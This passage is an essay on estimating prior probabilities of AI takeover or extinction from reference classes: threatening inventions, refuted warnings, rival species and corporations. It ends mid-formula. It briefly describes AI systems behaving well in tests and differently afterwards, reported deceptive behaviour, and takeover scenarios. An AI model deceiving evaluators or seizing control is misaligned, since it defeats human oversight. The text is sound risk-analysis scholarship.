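*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes two common choices for a and b. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p as equally likely, which means setting both to 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended setting both to 0.5, which makes the formula 1/(2 + 2n). After 10 threatening inventions with no disaster, Jeffreys's choice gives a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next one causes a disaster. After 100, the chance is about 0.5%.

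These figures depend heavily on the choice of a and b as well as on the historical record. Under Jeffreys's choice, the average value of p before any invention arrives is 50%, and there is a 20% chance that more than nine in ten threatening inventions end the world, which hardly anyone believes. Statisticians use this distribution because it has convenient mathematical properties and because a large body of data outweighs it. But the record of threatening inventions is small and contains no disasters.

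A forecaster who thinks inventions almost never end the world might choose Beta(0.01, 1), which has an average of about 1%. After 10 safe inventions, the chance that the next one ends the world is 0.01/11.01, or about 0.09%. That is about a fiftieth of the figure from Jeffreys's prior for the same record. But Beta(0.01, 1) is also odd, because it implies an even chance that p is below one in 10^30, and nobody could be that sure about inventions that don't exist yet.

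Forecasters who start from the same average can end up with very different estimates. Beta(1, 99) also has an average of 1%, but it is like having already watched 100 trials, so 10 more safe ones only lower the estimate to 0.9%. Someone who uses it thinks that about one threatening invention in a hundred is fatal, whereas someone who uses Beta(0.01, 1) thinks the rate is probably almost zero but might be large, and a few safe inventions make a large rate much less likely.

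Another option is to allow that p might be exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains a version that the biologist published in 1932. Haldane gave half the weight to p being zero and spread the other half evenly over all values. After n safe trials, the chance that p isn't zero has fallen to 1/(n + 2). If it isn't zero, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of disaster, as under Laplace's rule. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 2)², which shrinks much faster than Laplace's estimate as n grows. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys made the related suggestion of reserving some weight for both extremes, "never" and "always".

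| Assumption before counting | Chance before any inventions | After 10 safe inventions | After 100 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Haldane, half the weight on zero | 25% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Haldane's assumption suits a possible law of nature, which either has exceptions or doesn't. For inventions, it would imply a 50% chance that no possible invention could end the world, which is hard to accept when biologists can describe how an engineered disease might come close. If the forecaster puts only a 10% chance on the risk being zero, the estimate after 10 safe inventions is about 3.8% instead of 0.7%.

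Forecasters also know things about inventions that a simple count leaves out. *A Natural Law of Succession* notes that critics have faulted Laplace's rule for giving new kinds of events both too much probability and too little. It calculates that someone relying on the rule would need about 110 billion millennia to become as sure that there are no elephants on Mars as Laplace was that the sun would rise tomorrow. We don't need to wait that long because we know other things about elephants and Mars.

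Surviving 10 threatening inventions is strong evidence against a very high rate of fatal ones. If half of all threatening inventions were fatal, the chance of surviving 10 would be about 0.1%. But the chance would be 90% if 1 in 100 were fatal, and 99.9% if 1 in 10,000 were. Ten safe inventions are weak evidence for choosing between these two lower rates, so the forecaster's choice depends mostly on their starting assumption.

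### Freitas-Groff's count of threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff applied Jeffreys's choice to real inventions. He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction. He counted these both individually and by fairly distinct category. For a third count, he estimated how many past technologies would have worried him at the time, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction.

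He published the resulting probabilities rather than the counts, but we can recover the counts by running his formula backwards.

| What he counted | Implied n | Chance of extinction within 50 years of the next such invention | Rate that leaves a 1% chance of no extinctions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual threatening inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
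| Past technologies, estimated from today's share | about 7 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

For a 10-year period instead of a 50-year one, the implied counts are slightly higher, at 91, 10 and about 7.5, presumably because some inventions have existed for at least 10 years but less than 50.

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.01 for p, so it doesn't depend on a choice of a and b. With nine categories, an extinction rate of 40% would have left people only a 1% chance of surviving all nine. This limit is very loose, since even a rate of 25% would have left them about a 7.5% chance.

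Freitas-Groff thinks even the figures in the middle columns are too high. The calculation starts from a 50% chance of extinction and uses only the count, so it leaves out humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating the results as roughly an upper bound, and gives them far less weight than comparisons with new species or with other extinction threats. That seems right for a typical threatening invention, but it wouldn't hold for AI if there were good reasons to think AI much more dangerous than the others on the list.

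The estimates of 0.6% and 6.3% differ tenfold only because they count trials differently. If the true rate were 5% per trial, people would have had a 63% chance of surviving nine trials but only a 1.6% chance of surviving 81, so a 5% rate is much easier to believe if there were only nine. Counting every invention separately probably exaggerates the evidence, because a slightly better bomb is barely a new test of whether bombs can destroy the world. Grouping the inventions into nine categories understates the evidence if inventions in the same category were dangerous for different reasons.

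The same method works better for outcomes that have happened before, because the starting assumption matters less. Freitas-Groff also estimated the chance that a new invention transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution or writing did. He gets 17.8% over 50 years for inventions that might have seemed capable of it and 1.3% for historic inventions in general, but neither figure measures the chance of a takeover. Because some inventions have transformed the world, the history of invention is a better guide to whether AI will do so than to whether it will end the world.

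### Warnings that analysis refuted

Counting the feared inventions that people survived treats them all as the same kind of evidence, but people survived them for different reasons, in some cases because the feared danger never existed.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. He worried that it might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread by itself. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this.

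A 1946 Los Alamos report explains why physicists did not expect a nuclear bomb to ignite the atmosphere. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided and that each reaction released as much energy as possible. Even under these assumptions, hot electrons would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it, and the radiation would escape because air is transparent to it. The margin of safety became thin only at temperatures that no bomb then being considered could produce. As Bostrom points out, the physicists still called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

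Particle accelerators have prompted similar fears. A collision might create a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself, produce a black hole that doesn't evaporate, or set off vacuum decay. Bostrom reports that, according to the published analyses, the chance of any of these is completely negligible. The natural record of cosmic-ray collisions is better evidence of safety than the accelerators' own record, since a few decades without an accident couldn't rule out a one-in-a-million risk.

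Safety calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, physicists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. But if the analyses of the atmosphere and of accelerators are correct, the disasters that capable scientists described were physically impossible, and nobody had to be careful or lucky to survive them. This supports a low prior for the next alarming scenario, at least until someone has examined it closely.

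### Warnings that people acted on

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to transfer genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safeguards, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976. No known epidemic followed, and the agency relaxed the rules over the next few years as experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared.

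This case falls between a warning that was refuted and one that averted a disaster. The pause gave biologists time to study the risk, but they gathered most of the evidence under restrictions, so nobody knows what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning. Still, companies and laboratories have since used the technique on an enormous scale, so the original fear was probably largely mistaken.

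Nobody has refuted the warning about nuclear war. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air with radioactivity. By 1986, according to Bostrom, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 warheads, more than enough to devastate civilisation. Treaties and other efforts have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could also retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because submarines were hard to find, which reduced the temptation to strike first.

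No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but scholars disagree about how lucky that was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a list of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, think the risk was always low. If the first view implied a 45% chance of avoiding war and the second a 95% chance, the absence of war would favour the second by about 2 to 1, which isn't enough to settle the argument.

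A safe outcome is generally weak evidence that a technology was harmless if people worked to prevent the danger. Suppose a technology would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if everyone had ignored the warnings, and precautions stop nine catastrophes in ten. The chance of a safe outcome is then 95%, compared with 100% for a harmless technology. A safe outcome therefore favours harmlessness with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

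These cases show that people can respond well to a warning, and a forecaster who expects an equally good response to AI can lower their estimate. But a good response isn't guaranteed. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and ruling that out would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the bomb project might well have gone ahead because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. He sees the same pressure in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

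### Warnings that are still open

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) discusses the fear that terrorists or other small groups will engineer viruses much deadlier than any in nature. He cites research finding that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been skill rather than materials, and he expects advances in AI to make that skill easier to acquire. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get biological weapons.

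No calculation could rule out the danger of engineered disease in the way that physicists ruled out the ignition of the atmosphere. The best available check is to ask people who have thought about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while specialists gave a median of 10.25%. Clancy estimates from the tournament forecasts that the specialists put the yearly risk of extinction at about 140 times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups had debated the subject at length and still disagreed this much about its worst outcome, so it would be a mistake to count engineered disease as a danger that humanity has already survived.

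Mirror life is a newer worry. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In late 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

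Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells before they examined the danger, so in this case studying it more closely strengthened the warning. If people heed the warning, mirror life may later count as another averted disaster. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so the world's survival so far isn't evidence that it could survive one.

### How much the warnings support a low prior

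Someone who counted all six of these warnings as safe outcomes and used Jeffreys's choice would get 1/14, or about 7%, for the next one. If they counted only the atmosphere and accelerators, they would get 1/6, or about 17%. The estimate rises only because fewer safe outcomes bring it down from 50%. With Beta(0.01, 1), the same change raises the estimate from 0.14% to 0.33%. Six famous cases are also not a fair sample of all warnings, since people have forgotten many false alarms. Adding those would lower the estimate, but only to the extent that they were once as credible as the warnings about AI.

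The refuted warnings are the clearest evidence for a low prior because they show that many frightening ideas fail when experts examine them. But experts have examined the idea of AI takeover for years without refuting it, so it might belong with the warnings that survive scrutiny.

Suppose that 5 out of every 100 warnings are true, and that analysis refutes 80 of the 95 false ones and none of the true ones. Of the 20 that remain, 5 are true, so a warning that survives analysis has a 25% chance of being true, up from 5%. The increase is this large only if analysis could have refuted most false warnings by now. Physicists could determine whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they had reliable equations for how hot gas loses energy, but we have nothing comparable for predicting what a highly capable AI system will try to do. If analysis could refute only 10 of the 95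 false warnings, then 5 of the remaining 90 would be true, or about 5.6%. On that assumption, the failure to refute the AI warning is very weak evidence for it.

### Whether later inventions are more dangerous

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every invention, which is doubtful if inventions are becoming more powerful. Clancy recounts the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 argument that new technologies affect larger and larger areas, so people everywhere become more vulnerable to bad uses of them in any one country. Nobody could have killed everyone with gunpowder, so humanity's survival of gunpowder is little evidence that it could survive an engineered disease.

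Suppose the first threatening invention has a 0.01% chance of ending the world, and the chance doubles with each new one. People would have about a 90% chance of surviving the first ten, but the eleventh would have a 10% chance of killing them. If every invention were harmless, they would have a 100% chance of surviving the first ten. Surviving ten inventions is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if they are all harmless as if the danger doubles, so it is weak evidence that the eleventh is safe.

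The danger could also be falling. Clancy describes economic models in which people care more about staying alive and less about extra consumption as they grow richer, so they shift their spending towards safety. Some evidence suggests that rich countries have been doing this. Health has taken up a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. If safety improves faster than inventions become dangerous, p will fall, and an average over past inventions will overestimate the risk from the next one.

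Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* raises a more basic objection. He argues that random draws from an urn are a very crude model of invention. New technologies build on existing ones in steps that engineers can explain, so he believes researchers could map which technologies lead to others and find many of the dangerous ones in advance. He compares this to a good mechanic knowing which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every detail of every part. He also doubts Bostrom's claim that people have simply been lucky, since luck is very hard to prove.

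If Ćirković is right, a forecaster should rely less on the count and more on what people know about a particular invention. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere were in effect inspecting a ball before drawing it. But his objection doesn't show that the urn is safer. If inventors tend to reach simpler and weaker technologies first, the early draws are not a random sample, and a long run of harmless ones is less reassuring than the formula implies. Critics could add, as Ćirković acknowledges, that unpredicted technologies are the hardest to map.

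### Ordinary and novel technologies

Bostrom thinks the risk of an accidental catastrophe is usually negligible, but can be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates conditions that have never existed before. This is a reason to sort inventions before counting them. A faster engine or a better fertiliser does neither of these things. A nuclear explosion produced temperatures new to the Earth, which is why Teller's question about whether it could ignite the atmosphere was worth a serious calculation. The collisions in particle accelerators already happen in nature, although accelerators seem novel too.

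This choice changes n a great deal. If a forecaster treats AI as one more useful machine and compares it with 1,000 ordinary inventions, none of which ended the world, Jeffreys's prior gives an estimate of about 0.05% and Beta(0.01, 1) gives 0.001%. If they compare AI with the 81 threatening inventions implied by Freitas-Groff's figures, the estimates rise to 0.6% and 0.01%. If they think only three earlier technologies were novel in the relevant sense, the estimates are 12.5% and 0.25%.

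The large class contains many inventions that nobody had any reason to fear. A forecaster could make the prior as low as they liked by adding more of them, without learning anything about AI. This would be like estimating the danger of a new virus from the safety record of all new consumer products. The small class is more relevant, but it has only three cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the forecaster's starting assumption. An intermediate class of inventions that informed people at the time thought might cause a global disaster seems the most defensible, provided that the forecaster leaves out unresolved warnings and doesn't count closely related cases as separate trials.

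Some people think AI is dangerous because it could pursue its own goals more capably than humans can, which no earlier invention could do. For them, n is zero, so the formula gives 50% under Jeffreys's choice and 1% under Beta(0.01, 1), the same averages they started with. They learn nothing from counting inventions and need to look for a comparison outside the history of technology.

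## Deciding whether AI is compared with tools or with rival species

Forecasters disagree about which past events AI most resembles, and this choice can move the prior more than any other they make. They could group AI with tools such as electricity and the internet or, if it is an agent that pursues its own aims, with the arrival of a more capable species, or perhaps with governments and companies, which can do things no individual can. A forecaster who counts AI as one more threatening invention might start from Freitas-Groff's 0.6% chance of extinction, while one who compares it with the arrival of humans among the large animals might start from 50%.

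### The case for comparing AI with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the tool comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their definition of "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity, and they expect AI to transform the economy over several decades.

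People who compare AI with a rival species often rank animals, humans and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather compare power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, so an AI system that turned against people would face opponents who also had AI.

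Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can limit how much power AI gets, and that doing so is more practical than trying to give it the right aims. Many of those who fear superintelligent AI concentrate on its aims because they expect a capable enough system to gain power whatever anyone does. To limit a system's power, organisations can restrict its access to other computers, audit it before use, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. They can also try it on minor tasks first. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important.

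People who compare AI with tools can point to electricity as a reason to expect time to adapt. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

This case is weakest for AI systems that behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly with the help of other AI systems. If they are wrong about that, good behaviour on small tasks is poor evidence of good behaviour on large ones. Electric generators never posed this problem, because being inspected does not make a generator run more safely. Each time an AI agent gets past its limits,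 the incident provides some evidence about how well the defences work.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, says the essay's central argument jumps from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and then to the conclusion that AI is normal. It calls the conclusion a non sequitur. That seems right on this point. If AI spreads slowly, people may have time to notice a problem, but it could still be one that no earlier technology caused.

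In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They add that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can agree that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that it will be easy to control.

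This view doesn't by itself supply a prior for takeover, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. AI could remain a tool in the median outcome even if takeover had a probability of 5% or 10%. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, and that we can't learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Their work gives reasons for managing AI as we manage tools, but it doesn't support a prior of 1 in 1,000.

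### The case for comparing AI with a rival species

Bostrom made an influential comparison between AI and a rival species in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines become more intelligent than people, our fate might depend on them in the same way. Stuart Russell later called this the "gorilla problem", and Richard Ngo called it the "second species argument".

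Gorillas still exist, so the comparison with them is mainly about losing control. It supports a high prior for takeover more directly than one for extinction.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think the gap between AI and humans could become very wide. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times as fast. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Software is also far easier to copy and edit than a brain.

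Many people worry about AI because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable agent will tend to acquire them. Freitas-Groff points out that this reasoning should also apply to clever animals. If clever species usually left their neighbours alone, that would be evidence against the argument. He mentions competitive exclusion, a related theory in biology that two similar species can't coexist, and reports that it doesn't seem to have much empirical support.

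Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. This is a good objection to the gorilla comparison because it shows that greater intelligence alone isn't enough for one species to control another. He also notes that a single human without education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People may owe their position to culture and accumulated technology as much as to their brains. However, AI systems could also work in groups and use technology, and they would start with much of what people have learned.

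Carlsmith gives more weight to the control people have over how they build AI, though that control may not be enough to get the results they want. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans don't aim to leave as many as possible, and he finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering.

Another difficulty is that humans killed off other animals by hunting them and bringing diseases and predators, none of which sounds much like AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard to its neighbours, and AI might do that too. This is a fair reply to someone who wants the details to match exactly, but a more abstract description also fits more cases, including many in which the neighbours survived.

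### Three priors from the same extinctions

According to the research Freitas-Groff uses, about 50% of large-animal species died out in the period after humans arrived, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. If we treat humanity as one of these species and superhuman AI as the newcomer, the prior probability of human extinction is about 50%, the chance that a species picked at random died out.

This treats humans as the only relevant newcomer. But there are eight living species of great ape, all of them clever by the standards of other animals, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. If the newcomer is a great ape picked at random, the chance of extinction is

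1/8 × 50% + 7/8 × 0% = 6.25%

If the newcomer could be any of about 450 primate species, the chance is 50% divided by 450, or about 0.11%. All three calculations use the same facts about the large animals.

Freitas-Groff repeats the exercise with other measures of loss. One is the number of genera (groups of closely related species) lost, which he divides by the four genera of great apes and by the 72 genera of primates.

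| What died out, or may do so | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-animal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large-animal genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The best reason to compare AI with humans alone, rather than with intelligent species in general, is that only humans clearly have general intelligence, and the AI that people worry about would have it too. Gorillas can't do science or engineering, so the fact that they haven't caused extinctions tells us little about a system that can. But humans are a single case, and they stand out partly because of the damage they did. If we choose them because they caused extinctions, their record can't tell us how often intelligent newcomers do so.

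Dividing by eight addresses that problem by counting similar species that did no such damage. These are the great apes, which use tools and have large frontal lobes, the part of the brain most associated with planning. The division also puts Carlsmith's point about chimpanzees into numbers, since each harmless ape species counts as a case in which a cleverer species arrived and its neighbours survived.

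The argument for dividing by 450 is that intelligence comes in degrees, so a forecaster shouldn't count only the animals most like us. Freitas-Groff thinks the number of primate species reasonably approximates the number of species whose brains are as large for their body size as a gorilla's or a whale's. Some primates fall short of that, but he expects marine mammals and other animals to offset them. This argument is the least convincing of the three, because few people fear an AI that is smarter than us only in the way that a lemur is smarter than a lizard.

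Dividing by eight in effect gives superhuman AI a 1 in 8 chance of affecting us as humans affected large animals, and a 7 in 8 chance of being as harmless as a gorilla. The 1 in 8 figure depends only on how many ape species happen to be alive, which is not a good reason to choose it. A forecaster could instead set the fraction directly. For example, a one in three chance that AI resembles humans in this respect would give a prior of about 17%.

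Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether these figures are too high or too low for AI, but he leans slightly towards too low, because an AI that can improve itself might go further than any animal. They could also be too high, because people design AI. The figures apply only if superhuman AI exists, so anyone who doubts that it will exist has to lower them.

The extinctions also took tens of thousands of years, so the estimate depends on how quickly AI would act. Freitas-Groff considers two assumptions. If AI moves no faster than humans did, the chance of extinction in its first ten or fifty years is close to zero. If speed depends on the amount of computing, AI would have to perform as many computations as all human brains had performed by the time the large animals died out. He estimates a 24.7% chance that it could do this within ten years and treats it as certain within fifty. This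 second assumption reduces the 50% figure to about 12% for the first ten years and leaves it at 50% for the first fifty. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

### What control of resources measures

Freitas-Groff also asks what share of the world's resources a newcomer ends up controlling. For this question, he adds governments and corporations to the comparison, which combine many people's minds and so are in some sense more intelligent than any individual.

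| Who controls the resources | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, compared with other species | Land used | 50% |
| | Land modified | 15% |
| | Animal biomass, including livestock | 4% |
| | All biomass, including livestock | 0.02% |
| Governments | US government spending as a share of GDP | 44% |
| | Jobs in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states | 18% |
| | Global assets | 9% |
| | People who are citizens of a state | 99.9% |
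| Corporations | Global assets | 54–63% |

He again divides the human figures by the number of ape species, which lowers the land-use figure from 50% to 6.25%, and by the number of primate species, which lowers it to 0.11%. His weighted average for the first fifty years is 6% for species and 20% for governments and corporations. Across everything he considers, his prior for AI control over the resources humans now command ranges from 5% to 60%, and his prior for AI-caused extinction from 0.01% to 17%.

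The gap between the estimates for extinction and for control of resources comes from the classes Freitas-Groff includes besides species. For extinction, he includes asteroids, exploding stars and similar threats, which average about 0.005%. For control, he includes governments and corporations, at 20%, and forecasts of how much of the economy AI will run, which average about 30%. The species data give almost the same average for both outcomes, 6.7% for extinction and 6% for control, so a forecaster who relied only on them would find no such gap.

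The prior for takeover should still be higher than the prior for extinction. Most ways AI could cause extinction also involve takeover, since an AI that killed everyone and carried on would have taken control, and an AI could also take over without killing anyone. This reasoning doesn't establish how much higher the takeover prior should be.

Takeover means lasting control against human wishes. People often hand over control of resources while keeping the ability to take it back. Shareholders let managers run companies, and voters can replace the government that spends their taxes. An AI system that runs a power grid for its owners likewise controls a resource without having taken over. Carlsmith adds that corporations depend on human abilities and follow human values more than companies run entirely by machines would. The record of corporations may therefore make machine control look safer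 than it would be.

An average share can also describe very different futures. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to control 20% of the world's resources on average. They might be sure that AI will control a fifth and people the rest, which would not be a takeover. Or they might think there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI will control everything. If they also think that in half of those cases people will have agreed to this and be able to reverse it, their prior for takeover is 10%.

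Freitas-Groff left two other measures out of his extinction estimates because he decided that they mostly show absorption and assimilation. One is the loss of minority languages, 90% of which will disappear according to one projection. The other is self-employment, which was almost universal before the Industrial Revolution and now accounts for about 10% of people in the United States. Leaving them out seems right for extinction, but absorption is one way people might gradually lose control to AI, so these measures may be more relevant to takeover than he allows.

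### Reference class tennis

There are so many possible comparisons that people can always find one that supports what they already think. One person argues that the base rate is 0% because no invention has ever killed everyone, and another answers that it is 100% because a cleverer human-like species has appeared about a dozen times and the older species has always vanished. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, calls this "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

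Yudkowsky was replying to people who expected little or nothing unprecedented from self-improving AI. One had grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared self-improving AI with four earlier jumps in the speed of growth, which followed the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he projected an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a comparison, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would expect something just as strange. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their own examples.

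Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work well when there are many past cases and the next one resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. He compares this to drawing balls from the same barrel. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so their past experience was a better guide than their plans. Self-improving AI differs from farming or the origin of life in so many ways that Yudkowsky would rather reason about its causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

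Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky on nearly everything else about AI, but they make a similar point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the one that will produce the next. Past cases are a very good guide to coin tosses, a slightly worse one to car accidents, and a worse one still to political events. In 2015, for example, a forecaster could have classed a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases are a far worse guide to extinction from AI.

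Hanson replied under Yudkowsky's essay that he had never tried to stop the argument. He said that every forecast relies on abstractions, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that it matters how well grounded they are. He wanted to see the track record of people who had used those two to make predictions. This is a good answer to the view that reasoning about causes avoids the problem, because describing AI as an intelligent agent already groups it with the other intelligent agents we know.

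Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class shouldn't settle the question. But some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of estimates they produce shows what range is reasonable. Comparing them also shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. In his own data, the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

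Yudkowsky's barrel test shows that a base rate for AI deserves less trust than the students' record. But someone who hears a causal argument about AI still needs a starting probability to update, and a rough reference class is a better source for it than intuition.

### Tests for choosing a class

One way to test a reference class is to describe its past cases without their labels and ask what caused the outcome. In the species case, the animals had little time to adapt, the human hunters could eat other food when one kind of animal became rare, and the hunters' aims didn't require the animals to survive. AI could share the first two causes, since it might spread quickly and wouldn't need humans for food. The third is less clear, because people choose what to train AI to do, and AI depends on people to make its chips and electricity, at least at first.

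The same test applies to tools. Accidents with tools usually stay limited because a faulty machine doesn't try to prevent its own repair. A translation program doesn't either, but a system might if it has two properties that Carlsmith describes, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system with strategic awareness has a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what it could achieve by gaining power over people. "AI" covers both translation programs and systems with these properties, so a forecaster should decide which kind the question is about before choosing a reference class. Two forecasters can each choose the right class for the system they have in mind and still give priors a hundred times apart, if one is thinking of a translation program and the other of an autonomous planner.

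Forecasters should also choose the reference class before they know what estimate it gives. One complaint in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay is that people search for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, then present it as the neutral view. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down which cases count, what outcome matters and over what period before they look up the numbers. They can also ask whether they would have kept the class if the answer had been ten times higher or lower.

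The humans-only class does badly on this test because everyone knew about the extinctions before choosing it. Mammals that people have introduced to new places do better, because researchers can count every introduction whether or not it did harm. Freitas-Groff estimates that each introduced predator raised the chance of extinction for a given bird species by about 0.6 percentage points, and that introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it. But rats and stoats don't cause extinctions through superior intelligence, so this class does poorly on shared causes. A forecaster often has to choose between a few cases that resemble AI and many that don't.

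Finally, a small change in the definition shouldn't change the answer much. Biologists recognised the eighth great ape, the Tapanuli orangutan, only in 2017. Someone who did the calculation a year earlier would have divided by seven and got 7.1% instead of 6.25%, which hardly matters. Switching between measures of loss moves the great-ape figure between 2% and 17%, a wide but usable range. But moving from great apes to all primates lowers the main estimate 56-fold, so a forecaster who uses either figure needs a reason related to AI for including or excluding monkeys and lemurs.

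The figures for governments depend even more on what we count. Governments' share of the world is 9% if we count what they own and 99.9% if we count their citizens. Governments are good evidence that organisations can gain a great deal of control over individuals, but forecasters shouldn't put much trust in the 20% average.

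## Combining several priors, or declining to give a number

Forecasters who try several reference classes usually end up with several priors. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI takeover has a 0.001% chance if AI resembles an ordinary machine and a 10% chance if it resembles a rival species. These priors differ by a factor of 10,000, and two common ways of averaging them give results that differ nearly fiftyfold. The forecaster could also state a range or decline to give a number.

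### Two kinds of average

To take the arithmetic mean, the forecaster adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. For 0.001% and 10%, this gives about 5%.

To take the geometric mean of the odds, the forecaster converts each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root. Probabilities of 10% and 0.001% are odds of about 0.111 (1 to 9) and 0.00001. Their product is about 0.0000011, and its square root is about 0.00105, or a probability of about 0.1%.

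The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher prior. If the forecaster lowered the 0.001% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.1% to 0.001%.

The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several rival assumptions is true and the forecaster doesn't know which. In the example,

P(takeover) = P(machine) × P(takeover | machine) + P(rival) × P(takeover | rival)

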